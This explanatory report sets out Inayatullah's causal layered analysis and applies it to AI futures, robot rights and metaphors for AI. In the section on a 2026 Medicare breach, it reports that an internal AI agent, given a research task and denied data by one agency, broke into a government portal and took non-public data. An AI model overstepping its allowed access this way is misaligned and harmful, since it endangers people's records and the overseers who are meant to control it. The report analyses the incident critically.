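# Sohail Inayatullah's causal layered analysis applied to artificial intelligence futures

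## The four layers and how the method works

Causal layered analysis (CLA) is a method in futures studies, the field that examines possible, probable and preferred futures to inform present choices. Its users analyze an issue at four levels, from headlines down through systems and worldviews to metaphors, and then write a preferred version at the same levels. Sohail Inayatullah, a political scientist trained at the University of Hawaii, devised the method. He teaches at Tamkang University in Taiwan and holds a UNESCO chair in futures studies. In 2026, he and Ivana Milojević published a layered analysis of artificial intelligence.

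Inayatullah had used the method in workshops and courses for six years by the time its best-known publication, his *Causal Layered Analysis*, appeared in the journal *Futures* in 1998. *CLA Basics*, a page on Metafuture, the site he shares with Milojević, dates the method's development to the late 1980s. But in *The Causal Layered Analysis (CLA) Reader*, Inayatullah (2004) calls a 1993 workshop in Bangkok the place "where CLA was invented, if you will". The idea probably dates from the 1980s and the working procedure from the 1990s.

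In his 1998 article, Inayatullah presents CLA as a way to open up alternative futures and says that it does not predict the future. His usual example is population. Forecasters ask how many people there will be, but he asks why anyone counts "population" instead of thinking about communities, and why growth rates get more attention than levels of consumption. He questions the terms first because a forecast made in today's terms tends to reproduce today's options.

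### The layers

The **litany** is the official, rarely questioned account of an issue. It consists of trends, figures and headlines, often exaggerated and often used for political ends. These items appear unconnected, and people who hear them tend to feel helpless or wait for somebody else to act. The *Reader*'s rule of thumb for sorting workshop remarks is that litany statements are the ones a person could easily check, such as a claim that a district will run short of water within three years.

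**Systemic causes** are the economic, political, technical and institutional structures behind the litany. The evidence at this level is interpreted data and technical explanation, as in policy reports. A typical remark is that better government management would prevent the shortage. Speakers at this level may dispute the data, but they accept how the problem is framed.

The **worldview** layer consists of the assumptions and ways of speaking that make the system seem natural. An analyst finds them by comparing how different groups construct the same issue. Inayatullah separates stakeholders' interests from ideologies, civilisational outlooks and "epistemes", the limits that a period or culture sets on what people can know. Statements at this level are broad, hard to verify and usually non-negotiable. One example is the claim that water needs a Left-Green system rather than a market.

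**Myth/metaphor** is the story or image, often unspoken, through which people feel and understand the issue. The evidence is proverbs, slogans and old tales. Water, for example, may be seen as a gift without limit, as drought and starvation, or as a challenge that human ingenuity always meets. In *Causal Layered Analysis*, a practitioners' guide for the French foresight organisation Futuribles, Inayatullah (2019) says that a metaphor does not work if it needs explaining, and that facilitators should politely stop anyone who starts to explain one.

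The speakers and remedies also differ by layer. The table combines the pairings in the 1998 article with examples from the water case. Inayatullah treats these pairings as tendencies, with some overlap.

| Layer | Who usually speaks | Who acts | Kind of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litany | News media, officials | Government or corporations | Short-term measures, such as rationing |
| Systemic causes | Policy institutes, academics, editorial writers | Partnerships between institutions | Legislation, mediation, better management |
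| Worldview | Writers in fringe journals | Citizens and voluntary associations | Changed values and habits of consumption |
| Myth/metaphor | Artists, mystics | Leaders and artists | A new story, which planners can rarely design |

### The debt to poststructuralism

The 1998 article is subtitled "poststructuralism as method". Poststructuralism is a current in late twentieth-century philosophy and social theory, associated here mainly with Michel Foucault. Its adherents treat the categories people think in as products of history and power rather than neutral labels. Inayatullah draws five tools from it. Deconstruction takes a text apart to ask whom it privileges and whom it silences. Genealogy traces how one way of speaking won out over others. "Distance" uses remote or utopian scenarios to make the present look strange. "Alternative pasts and futures" treats the past, like the future, as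 open to rival readings. Reordering knowledge asks how other civilisations would arrange the same categories. One of his 1998 examples was the phrase "rights of robots", which he thought would make readers see rights as the outcome of political struggles and wonder what counts as life.

Inayatullah departs from the poststructuralists in two ways. First, many of them regard deconstruction as an anti-method that unsettles categories but cannot serve as a recipe, whereas Inayatullah (2009) insists in the handbook chapter *Causal Layered Analysis* that the analyst must also reconstruct. Second, he found it unhelpful to treat every account of the world as one more discourse of equal standing, as relativism does, so he arranged them in ranked layers. The vertical arrangement comes from the Indian spiritual teacher P. R. Sarkar, who described the mind as a set of shells through which a person moves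 inward toward truth.

### Down, across and back up

A session starts from a specific problem. In the deconstruction, participants state the litany, then ask what system produces it, which worldview makes that system look normal and which metaphor underlies that worldview. At each level they note who could act and how. Next they look at the issue as other stakeholders or cultures see it, until somebody finds a better metaphor. In the reconstruction, they work upward from that metaphor to a worldview that fits it, a system that would support that worldview, and a new litany, which may be a headline or a measurable target. In the Futuribles guide, Inayatullah advises presenting one new metaphor and two or three changes to the system rather than five metaphors and ten interventions.

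A 1994 seminar on falling enrolments at Southern Cross University in Australia is one of the most detailed examples in the 1998 article. At the litany level, the professors saw an external problem that government should fix, for instance with more scholarships. Asked for systemic causes, they suggested that the faculty was too busy with research, that a jobs boom was drawing students into work, or that the pool of students had shrunk. Those answers pointed toward further study or partnerships with industry. At the worldview level, participants argued that conventional education no longer fitted the job market or what students learned elsewhere, so the university would have to rethink its values and structure. The deepest level held a question about whether schooling frees people or controls them, and two images of the university, as a prison and as a garden of knowledge. The group then used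 the garden image in a visioning exercise, where participants imagined the futures they wanted.

The case illustrates well how the proposed remedy changes with the framing, but it is weaker as evidence about enrolments. The article lists competing systemic causes without testing them, and it doesn't report a new system built on the garden or any later student numbers. One of the causes is also hard to reconcile with the dates. Inayatullah mentions a change of government from Labor to Liberal, which the *Reader* specifies as federal, but Labor held federal office until 1996.

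His work on health in Mongolia shows the upward half more clearly. On the podcast Imaginize World, he starts from high rates of gastric cancer, moves to diet, stress and lack of exercise, and then to the country's shift from a socialist economy with collective responsibility to a market economy with personal responsibility. The metaphor on the way down was about individual choice. The new one, in English, was "a healthy bite". The group used it to build a worldview centred on wellbeing and a set of measures: higher taxes on junk food, anti-smoking programmes, and screening outside the city. The new litany was a dramatic fall in gastric cancer, which is a target, not a result.

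He also applied the method to a participant, a practice he calls inner CLA. A woman who ran several hospitals described herself as a goldfish, with a short attention span and a duty to please surgeons, nurses, patients and the ministry all at once. Her replacement image was bamboo, flexible enough to let the distractions pass. A notice by idayu (2022) of a two-day World Health Organization workshop also mentions the fish and the bamboo, but there the fish stands for being the centre of attention and having too much work. In the 2009 handbook, Inayatullah sets out the full version, in which people ask how they present themselves to the world, which of their several "selves" is in charge, what model of reality they live by, and what story they tell about their life. He includes this because a leader who stays the same may be part of what the new strategy has to overcome.

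### Root causes and scenarios

Root-cause analysis, used in engineering and hospital safety, traces a failure to a condition whose removal would stop it recurring. CLA also looks for underlying causes, but it can redefine the problem in the process, as Inayatullah's example of medical error shows. In his Futuribles guide, he puts deaths related to medical mistakes in the United States at more than 100,000 a year. The litany response is to retrain particular doctors. An investigator looking for root causes would go on to long hours, badly designed hospitals and poor communication between departments, and might reasonably stop there. Inayatullah continues to a reductionist style of medicine that connects poorly with patients, and to phrases such as "I am an expert of my body", with which patients challenge the doctor's authority. The problem is now the relation between doctor and patient rather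 than error. He still uses every layer, so retraining and shorter shifts remain worth doing after the metaphor has been identified.

Scenario planners write several futures and compare them. Inayatullah thinks of this as horizontal work and of CLA as vertical, and he uses them together. In his example of urban parking, one scenario adds parking spaces, another has people working from home, a third allocates spaces by lottery, and a fourth does without cars. In a layered exercise these scenarios differ in depth, since the first accepts the car-based city and the last gives it up, whereas an ordinary exercise might present them as four options of the same kind. Practitioners can run CLA before writing scenarios, to widen the range, or afterwards, to check that each scenario has its own system, worldview and story.

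### What "causal" means

In the Futuribles guide, Inayatullah calls causality complex, emergent and "driven by narrative". He rejects the simple chain that the name "causal layered analysis" suggests, in which a metaphor produces a worldview, the worldview produces a system and the system produces a headline. That leaves several weaker claims, which do not all need the same evidence.

The most modest claim is that the way people frame a problem limits the solutions they consider and the people they expect to act. The enrolment seminar illustrates this, and it is hard to dispute. A bolder claim is that an unspoken belief can defeat an official policy. The guide describes a role-play in which civil servants were supposed to develop a policy on working from home, but participants speaking for the system and the ministry turned out to think workers were lazy and should stay in the office. The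 belief plausibly had an effect here, although the evidence is one facilitator's anecdote. Inayatullah's most philosophical claim is that discourses not only cause an issue but "constitute" it, since without the category of population nobody could have a problem of overpopulation. That may be true, but it is a point about how descriptions depend on concepts, and it gives no reason to expect that changing the metaphor will change the birth rate.

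None of these claims gives an analyst a way to choose between rival causes. In the same guide, Inayatullah considers a reported rise in cancer rates among Australian women. He offers better screening, more smoking and overwork as possible explanations, each with its own worldview and remedy, and then lists a few sayings that might lie underneath ("It's a man's world", "Women can do it all"). He rightly notes that the headline loses its significance if screening explains the rise, but it would take epidemiology to find out whether it does. Several metaphors fit every candidate cause, so finding an apt one is no evidence that the cause above it is real.

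The boundaries between layers are also loose. In the 1998 account of a workshop on Bangkok's traffic, the "Big City" outlook inherited from colonialism belongs to the worldview layer. In the *Reader*, the prose moves it down to myth, while the accompanying table leaves it at worldview. Inayatullah holds that arguing over what goes where defeats the purpose. That is sensible for leading a workshop, but someone tracing causes needs to know which thing acts on which. The lowest layer, myth, is also hard to translate. *Myth in CLA*, a paper in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, proposes splitting it for Chinese readers into "core belief" and "heroic myth".

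### Is the bottom layer the deepest?

The futurist Peter Bishop objected early on that CLA treats deeper layers as better ones. In the *Reader*, Inayatullah replies that every society, including an improved one, generates its own litany, and that staying at the level of myth without attending to systems or data leads to disaster. For him, the important thing is to move up and down the layers. Yet he writes in the same chapter both that CLA does not privilege any level and that it places a "higher" value on depth, and it is not obvious how to reconcile the two.

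Advocates of Integral futures developed the objection systematically. They build on the American writer Ken Wilber, who sorts perspectives into four quadrants by whether they concern individuals or groups and whether they look from outside or from within. Riedy, in *An Integral extension of causal layered analysis* (2008), placed the four layers on this grid. The litany and systemic causes fall mainly in the outside quadrants, which cover behaviour and systems, while worldview and myth both fall in a single inside quadrant, shared culture. On this reading, going from systems to myths changes the subject of the analysis without necessarily making it deeper. Riedy added that people can analyse culture superficially, and that depth comes from the analyst's own development. He also found the individual's inner life almost missing from CLA. He still considered the method valuable as a corrective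 to a culture preoccupied with externals, and suggested redrawing the layers as developmental levels within each quadrant.

That proposal has its own drawback, because somebody has to decide which participants are more developed, and the reply is strongest on this point. According to Collins and Hines's (2011) history of the school, *Futures* gave critics of Integral work an issue in 2010, two years after giving the Integral authors theirs. Inayatullah (2010), in *Theory and practice in transformation*, accuses Riedy and his ally Richard Slaughter of defining CLA in their own terms and then ranking it beneath their own framework. He lists five errors, among them that Riedy overlooked inner CLA, misread how poststructuralists treat the self, and presented the method as merely cultural when its users also work with data and systems.

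The charge about inner CLA is fair to the method as it stood by 2010. It is less clearly fair to Riedy, who worked from the 2004 *Reader*, where the introduction's list of uses includes only academic research and workshops. The corresponding list in the 2009 handbook adds self-inquiry. As for the cultural label, Riedy cites Inayatullah himself as placing CLA in the cultural quadrant in 2004. The appeal to movement between layers is a good answer to anyone who thinks CLA ignores data, but it doesn't explain why myth should lie below systems. Inayatullah concludes that people can use either framework, depending on the person, the time and the place. On that view, "deepest" is a claim about what proves useful in a workshop, and a facilitator could check it by looking at what the participants do afterwards.

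## AI hype, fears and governance read layer by layer

Inayatullah and Milojević first made much of their case about AI when writing about the internet. In a 1999 article, they argued that a technology its promoters called liberating would reproduce the inequalities around it. A later version, *From Billions Of Silences To Global Civilizational Conversations* (Inayatullah and Milojevic, 2002), begins with the promoters' predictions. Bill Gates expected an upheaval on the scale of the printing press, and Nicholas Negroponte of MIT's Media Lab expected a generation free of old prejudices. Inayatullah and Milojević respond that the internet also "silences billions of people", among them most women, the poor and nations that do not speak English. They argue that if these groups ever catch up, it will be on the terms and in the language of the people already ahead.

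In *Power and the Futures of the Internet*, Inayatullah and Milojević (2015) revisited the argument. They admitted that they had not foreseen how fast mobile phones would spread in poorer regions, or that Africans would lead in sending money by phone. Online petitions and protest movements had won real victories, but the same networks had given a few well-placed broadcasters, from Fox News to the Islamic State group, far more influence than everyone else. They called this a "both/and" process, a more cautious position than they took in 1999.

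Only the 2015 text contains a causal layered analysis. It has four small tables, one for each scenario of the internet's future, although the fourth has no column for the present. AI is marginal in all of them. It appears as the system layer of the fourth scenario, and in a future health system imagined at a workshop in Bangladesh, where village health workers would send information to experts in Dhaka until smart software could make the diagnosis. Inayatullah's later work adds little layered analysis of AI. The two titles in Metafuture's *Articles by Sohail Inayatullah* that name AI or ChatGPT both use the Futures Triangle, a different method that weighs the pull of the future against the push of the present and the weight of the past. A layered reading of AI therefore rests mainly on one table from 2026.

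Before that table, Inayatullah had described the AI debate in three phases on Imaginize World. In the first, people say that AI will emancipate everyone. In the second, they see that it amplifies existing inequity and ask how it is biased. In the third, they ask what an AI for emancipation would look like. The second and third phases correspond to the two halves of a CLA, deconstruction and reconstruction.

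It is doubtful that the phases occurred in this order. Safiya Noble published *Algorithms of Oppression*, a standard work on bias in search engines, in 2018, four years before ChatGPT set off the present wave of promises. The phases make more sense as steps in an argument. Inayatullah's comparison with food best explains the third step, AI for emancipation. If science can produce enough protein for all, somebody has to decide whether to sell it or make it free, and who owns the patents. AI for emancipation likewise raises questions of ownership as much as design.

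### The 2026 table

Milojević and Inayatullah (2026) end *Love, Power, and Spirit* with a table of their joint position, condensed here.

| Layer | Current reality | Transformed reality |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | Algorithmic violence, data extraction, digital exclusion, more insecure work; AI mainly for efficiency and speed | AI tutors, learning everywhere, platforms for personal growth, a global democratic process |
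| Systemic causes | Late-stage capitalism with technocratic, Western and male-dominated structures; wealth at the centre; reactive regulation | A digital commons, community economics, global regulations for equity |
| Worldview | Techno-utopianism, linear progress, materialism; AI as a neutral tool; damage to others as the "cost of progress" | An inclusive, ecological outlook with room for spiritual and intuitive knowledge; humans, AI and spirit evolve together |
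| Myth/metaphor | AI as a monster or a bureaucrat in a Wild West | AI as a mirror and a partner in a living network |

The first entry in the litany row, algorithmic violence, is the authors' own concept. It means the use of AI to support existing social ills such as war, class inequality and patriarchy, often quietly, through categories that make some people visible and others invisible. It is an odd item for this layer because litany items should be easy to check, and a claim of algorithmic violence takes a good deal of interpretation. The rise in insecure work is a better fit. Most of the good news on the transformed side is about education.

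For the system row, Milojević and Inayatullah draw on P. R. Sarkar, the teacher who also inspired the vertical order of the layers. Sarkar divided people by their way of knowing into workers, warriors, intellectuals and accumulators of capital, and held that under late capitalism the first three serve the fourth. The remedy in the right-hand column is cooperatively owned AI platforms that spread wealth instead of concentrating it. The worldview row draws on a 2005 book in which Milojević named three pillars of the dominant view of the future: technology can solve every problem, progress is linear, and civilisation exists to accumulate goods. The myth row pairs frightening or dull images of AI with friendlier ones.

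Milojević and Inayatullah place AI hype two layers below the litany, as techno-utopianism, although a newspaper reader would look for it in the litany itself. This treats a company's forecast as a symptom of a belief about progress, so an analyst can skip asking whether the forecast is correct. That is a weakness, because some optimistic forecasts come true, as Milojević and Inayatullah found with mobile phones. Fears fill the current litany and appear again in the myth row as a "Surveillance Monster". Governance is mostly in the system row, with reactive regulation in the left column and global regulation in the right.

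### Four scenarios and their regulators

The article also presents four change progression scenarios, ordered by how deeply things change. They differ in who regulates AI, if anyone does.

In the no-change future, the "Wild West Web" or "Techbrotopia", companies prey on users in the name of freedom, and the market is the only regulator. Public education decays, and gig platforms manage a growing class of workers without job security. In the marginal future, "Don't Rock the Virtual Boat", national governments do the minimum for fear of missing the AI revolution. They and their regional blocs react to the worst abuses, retrain workers and pay a basic income unevenly, but wealth still gathers at the centre.

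The adaptive future has cooperative AI platforms and global regulations that secure quality and equity on learning platforms. The authors also imagine a world of one person, one vote, in which AI safeguards the democratic process. They do not explain who would write the global rules or what would happen to a country that ignored them. They name no form of regulation for the radical future, in which humans, AI and spirit evolve together. They write that the task is "not just to regulate AI" but to cultivate awareness in the people who make and use it. The word "just" suggests that some regulation would remain.

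The right-hand column of the table mixes the last two futures. Its top two rows, which cover the tutors, the commons and the global rules, come from the adaptive scenario, and its bottom two come from the radical one. Milojević and Inayatullah hold that "systems transform only when we do", so for them the spiritual worldview supports the commons. But many people could back a publicly owned AI platform without sharing that worldview, and the article gives no reason to think the platform would then fail.

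Milojević and Inayatullah's most concrete demand about governance, which appears outside the table and the scenarios, is for "global, implementable rules on the use of weaponized AI". They compare this need with the need for rules on nuclear weapons and war drones. Their example is the war in Gaza, which they call a genocide and where they say programmers set the number of deaths allowed for each Hamas operative killed. They cite no source for this and do not say what the rules would forbid. Still, a number of that kind in targeting software would be something specific to inspect or prohibit, and the scenarios give lawmakers nothing as specific.

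### Drop-down menus and detention deaths

The article's longest example of algorithmic violence is the drop-down menu. A person born in Yugoslavia, where Milojević grew up, may find that a visa form doesn't list it and that they must choose another country to continue. Other forms offer only two genders, or leave informal teaching and care work off the list of occupations. Milojević and Inayatullah argue that every exclusion is somebody's choice. They coin terms for this violence, including "ontocide" for the erasure of an identity and "chronocide" for the loss of historical memory.

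The drop-down menu is a good example of exclusion by design, because somebody chose what to put on the list. Milojević and Inayatullah point out that an extra box for "other, please specify" would repair much of the damage. But the menu is a weak example of AI, because it is a fixed list that doesn't learn or infer anything. Milojević even had the opposite experience with ChatGPT, where she found that her non-standard English was no disadvantage and that she was on a level with native speakers. A program that accepts free text could also let her write "Yugoslavia". The article later treats better grammar for the benefit of native speakers as only marginal change, which is fair, but that doesn't make the menu a product of AI. Milojević and Inayatullah don't describe a case where answers from such forms fed a model that decided visa cases. That would make the example relevant, because the model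 would inherit the missing categories.

They go further, calling the link from digital omission to human erasure "not metaphorical" and "measurable". They cite two deaths in immigration detention as support. Hamid Khazaei, a 24-year-old Iranian asylum seeker in Australia's offshore system, died of septicaemia in Brisbane after a treatable leg infection and a late transfer from Papua New Guinea. Wishma Sandamali, a Sri Lankan woman in Japan, sought protection from domestic violence, and the authorities detained her for overstaying her visa. Activists say she died emaciated and without adequate medical care.

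These deaths do not establish a measurable link, or even a digital one. The article attributes Khazaei's death to delay, negligence and bureaucratic obstruction. It says "the algorithm" had no field for "help needed" in Sandamali's case, but it identifies no algorithm, so the sentence is a metaphor. The article also measures nothing. Testing for a link would require, for example, comparing refusals or medical delays before and after an agency automated a decision. The two cases are good evidence that indifferent institutions can kill people, a serious charge that predates digital systems.

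The table also omits loss of control over advanced AI, where systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Every harm in the left-hand column comes from companies, governments or designers who use AI as they intend or don't care about the effects. This follows from Milojević and Inayatullah's description of AI as a mirror and multiplier that "amplifies what is", since a mirror has no behaviour of its own. They also quote with approval Asli Simsek's view that the challenge is "not to control intelligence, but to grow our own". The omission therefore looks partly deliberate, but they don't argue for it.

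### The same diagnosis without the layers

Richard Slaughter, one of the two critics Inayatullah answered in the Integral dispute, came to a similar diagnosis without using CLA. His *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma* (2024) starts with the decline of public foresight. He argues that as governments moved to the right, they lost interest in bodies such as the US Office of Technology Assessment, and companies stopped seeking permission. Google and Facebook built products in secret or without regard for privacy, and OpenAI followed the same "playbook" with ChatGPT. Beneath this he finds a "technoscientific" worldview, in which science serves the market and people come to see themselves as complicated machines. In his account, a technology first enables society, which then depends on it, becomes vulnerable, and is finally threatened.

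In CLA terms, this is an account of systems and worldview, and it closely matches the left-hand column of the 2026 table. The agreement gives the diagnosis some support, though less than if the account came from outside critical futures studies. It also means that a person can reach the diagnosis without using CLA.

The two accounts differ on what AI is. Slaughter calls it "merely a tool" that will never be conscious, and prefers the term "machine learning". Milojević and Inayatullah think the word "tool" hides AI's role as a companion or co-evolving entity. Inayatullah, but not Milojević, also sees potential for AI sentience and legal personhood. Slaughter agrees with them that technology is never neutral, since a tool can serve its maker's interests. Part of his case is dated. He writes that there is nothing "remotely 'intelligent'" about pattern recognition, and ends with a 2023 television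 test in which a comedy script by ChatGPT failed to amuse, but systems from 2023 are a poor guide to what agents could do by 2026.

Slaughter is more useful on governance. He discusses a proposal by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman for three overlapping international regimes: one to establish the facts about risk, one to prevent an arms race and one to manage disruption. He welcomes such plans but judges them inadequate, because their designers share the technoscientific worldview and because hostile states don't trust each other enough to carry them out. The objection about trust applies equally to the global regulations in the 2026 table. Slaughter offers a fundable alternative, a new international network of technology assessment organisations with democratic oversight of the results.

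### One breach, two readings

The 2026 breach of an Australian Medicare portal is a good test for the method because an AI agent was certainly involved and the events are documented. The following analysis is this report's illustration, not the work of Inayatullah or Milojević.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, without the public models' usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.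 Staff found the email the next day when they checked the inbox. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response to the breach (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". It also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

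An analyst could fill the layers with the company at the centre or with the state at the centre.

| Layer | The company | The state |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | An AI agent hacks Medicare, and OpenAI takes 83 days to report it | The government overlooks a warning, and the prime minister's office hears nine days later |
| Systemic causes | Developers run agents on the live internet without the usual safeguards and disclose incidents at their own pace | An agency with vast data holdings has a vulnerable portal and a slow route for warnings |
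| Worldview | Innovate first and repair the damage later | Manage bad news before sharing it |
| Myth/metaphor | "Better to ask forgiveness than permission" | "No news is good news" |
| Reconstruction | "Knock first": strict limits on agents in training, and a legal deadline for disclosure | "A stitch in time": regular security tests, and staff who watch the inbox day and night |

Evidence supports both columns. The missing safeguards and the long delay support the first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) adds that Australia's land and renewable energy make it attractive for AI data centres, which could make a government reluctant to be strict. For the second, ANAO, the national audit office, reports that Services Australia holds data on about 27.5 million people. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*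 reports an audit finding that the agency took 50 days or more to notify the privacy regulator in 117 of 165 data breaches. The tabled emails also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

The choice of column matters because the government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. The first reading leads to a law on developers, and the second to repairs inside a public agency. Two competent analysts could start from the same documents and recommend different things, and CLA has no step for deciding between them. It does badly here on reliability, the ordinary standard that different people applying a method to the same material should get similar results. Inayatullah and Milojević's 2015 tables vary in the same way. One lists the worldview of the present-day internet as "Flat, ecology" and another as an "Informational battle of worldviews",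 apparently to suit the future in the next column.

Dates can settle some of the disagreement. Of the 92 days between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office, 83 had passed before OpenAI sent its email, so the company accounts for most of the delay. The agency was responsible for the security hole in the portal. Neither column addresses why an AI agent with a research task broke into a server. The second would be much the same if a human had broken in, and someone worried about loss of control would want a third column that starts from the agent's behaviour.

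A defender who values plural readings would say that reliability is the wrong standard, because considering other stakeholders' views is meant to produce a second column, and each column contains remedies that the other lacks. Australia could adopt a disclosure deadline and also monitor its inbox. This is a good answer for generating options, but it is less help to a minister with time for only one bill, and it depends on somebody drawing up the second column. In the 2026 article, Milojević and Inayatullah offer four futures of AI but only one present, under the heading "Current Reality". An engineer at an AI company or an official in a privacy regulator would probably have described that present differently.

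## Metaphors for humans and intelligent machines

The bottom row of the 2026 table, in which AI turns from a monster into a partner, has the longest history in Inayatullah's work. In the 1980s he was a young researcher for the Hawaii Judiciary, whose futures programme forecast caseloads and looked for issues that judges had not yet noticed, including whether a robot could hold rights.

In "The Rights of Robots: Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century" (1988), Inayatullah and his colleague Phil McNally argued that robots would one day have legal rights. The article starts from the work of the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who had proposed legal rights for trees. Stone held that rights are legal conventions, and that every extension of them looked unthinkable until somebody made it. To hold a right, in his account, the holder must be able to start a legal action, the court must consider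 the injury to the holder, and the remedy must benefit the holder. A slave has no right in this sense if a stranger beats him and his owner collects the damages. A guardian may sue on the holder's behalf, as for a child, so a robot would not need to argue its own case.

McNally and Inayatullah saw a strong possibility that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years (between 2013 and 2038), though not the same rights as humans. They expected robots to gain rights only if that strengthened the capitalist system, and thought the law would most likely treat them as slaves. They also imagined a manufacturer telling a court that its robot had reprogrammed itself and so should pay the damages.

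The article already uses the political scientist Neal Milner's theory of how an image can change the law. Milner divided the emergence of new rights into stages. Imagery comes first, because people have to picture the potential holder of the rights as a rational actor. The next stages are an ideology to justify the picture, shifts in who holds authority, support networks, lawyers and finally government action.

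A decade later, in *The Rights of Your Robots*, Inayatullah (1998) called the article his most ridiculed piece. Pakistani colleagues had told him they were still waiting for human rights. He replied that people resist the idea of robot rights partly because they think rights are in fixed supply, and that refusing even to consider robots is an example of how they treat humans, animals and cultures unlike their own. He asked whether the robot could enter "as friend". His reply makes the robot a good test case for thinking about power, but does not settle whether we owe the robot itself anything.

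### Six images of AI

Milojević and Inayatullah report four metaphors from their workshops: the surveillance monster, the bureaucratic assistant, the guardian angel and the liberator of souls. They assign the monster and the assistant to the present and leave the other two out of their table. For the future they recommend the relational mirror, the partner in evolution and the mycelium network, along with a "Gaia of Civilization".

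Some of the recommended images also came from other people. A senior futurist told the two authors that using AI felt like cheating, then decided to see it as a gift and a partner. The mycelium, the fungal threads that connect trees, was a name for the future in workshops they led. The authors do not explain what each image implies for agency, responsibility and governance, but the implications probably differ a good deal.

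| Image and relation | Place in the article | Who acts | Who is responsible | Governance that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance monster (threat) | Workshops; present reality | AI, apparently by its own will | Unclear, since the image hides whoever bought the system | Bans and containment |
| Bureaucratic assistant (servant) | Workshops; present reality | AI, under rules it did not write | The office that uses it | Audits and a right of appeal |
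| Guardian angel (protector) | Workshops only | AI, for a person's own good | The provider, if it owes a duty of care | Duties like those of a trustee |
| Relational mirror (reflection) | Recommended | Only people | Designers and users | Rules for people and companies |
| Partner in evolution (companion) | Recommended | People and AI, which may disagree | Both | Negotiation, perhaps legal personhood |
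| Mycelium network (network) | Recommended | The whole network | Hard to assign | Shared care of a commons |

The recommended images conflict with one another. A mirror has no interests, so nobody can wrong it or blame it, and any improvement has to come from the people in front of it. A partner might have interests, and it could refuse a request, want something in return, or betray the people who rely on it. The authors' call to cultivate awareness in those who make and use AI fits the mirror, while the question of AI rights only makes sense for something like the partner. They also quote Asli Simsek's hope for a machine that is "neither master nor servant", which is true of a mirror only in a trivial sense.

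Milojević and Inayatullah write of practical help in the near term and questions about sentience in the long term, so the images could be read as stages, with AI a mirror today and a partner later. But that change would require different laws, and they do not say what would show that it had happened. The mycelium image also makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a decision. Someone refused a loan by an AI system needs the name of a lender to complain to, and a reference to "the network" does not provide one.

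### Four hands, and a mind for the machine

Inayatullah uses another series of images for the economy. On Imaginize World, he starts with Adam Smith's invisible hand, the market, which he says worked for a while. The second image is the visible hand of a state that intervenes, as in East Asia. He thinks the world is now moving toward "shared hands", meaning cooperatives and peer-to-peer platforms that regulators keep safe and fair. When New Zealand's government asked during the COVID years what infrastructure a wellbeing economy would need, the participants settled on this image. By 2080 he wants "magical hands", which he calls utopian and describes as AI with an advanced spiritual consciousness and enough goods and services flowing freely to everyone.

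The joint article uses the first three hands for its first three scenarios and describes the state's hands as "visible but hesitant". Inayatullah adds the magical hands in the interview.

Identifiable people control the visible hand of the state and the shared hand of the cooperative. Voters can remove a minister, and members can question a cooperative's board. Critics of markets distrust Smith's invisible hand because nobody controls it, and the magical hand has the same defect. Inayatullah does not say who could overrule a spiritually advanced AI that distributed goods badly.

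The step to magical hands requires a machine with a mind, an idea that Inayatullah takes from P. R. Sarkar. He and Milojević write that in the late 1950s Sarkar described a coming phase in which mind would enter technology. As McNally and Inayatullah explain the doctrine, mind is present in everything, most developed in humans, less so in animals and plants, and least in rocks. It evolves toward full awareness and looks for vehicles to express itself, of which the brain is a good one. As technology becomes more subtle, it too can carry more mind. In this doctrine, an engineer would build something fit to receive consciousness rather than create consciousness itself.

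Sarkar's doctrine explains why the hoped-for co-evolution includes spirit alongside humans and AI. It also makes the hope very hard to check, because it provides no measure of subtlety for deciding whether a chatbot has more mind than a thermostat. Without Sarkar's premise, co-evolution means only that people become wiser about the machines they build. The joint article often seems to mean just that. It calls for awareness in AI's "design, purpose, and use", and mentions sentient machines as a possibility that "lingers".

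### Do metaphors shape technology?

Milojević and Inayatullah call metaphors "frames for action" that affect how people develop, use and govern technology. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Metaphors frame action.
2. The present metaphors for AI support domination.
3. New metaphors can change worldviews and, through them, systems.
4. People should therefore choose their metaphors for AI deliberately.

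In the best-known experiments on the first premise, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison and asked what the city should do. In one version, the reports differed by a single word, which described crime as either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city. Of those who read "beast", 71 per cent proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 54 per cent of those who read "virus". Participants generally attributed their answers to the crime figures and overlooked the metaphor.

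Later tests of this result have been mixed. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments, adding a version without a metaphor. In two, they also asked for people's preferences before they read the text. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever version they saw. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that opinion on crime had shifted in the meantime. They updated their measures, ran two new experiments and found the effect again. So a metaphor can probably change opinions, but the effect depends on the wording, the topic and how researchers measure it.

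*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Pranav Khadpe and colleagues, 2020) reports a more directly relevant experiment, on AI itself. In it, 260 people worked with a conversational agent that humans secretly operated. The researchers varied only the metaphor that introduced the agent, such as a toddler or an experienced butler. People rated the agent more highly when the metaphor had implied little competence. In a later study, however, potential users were more drawn to systems whose metaphors implied competence and warmth. These results support the first premise, but they are a problem for anyone who hopes to improve relations with AI by giving it a grander name. "Partner in evolution" sets high expectations, and users may turn against a partner that behaves like an ordinary chatbot.

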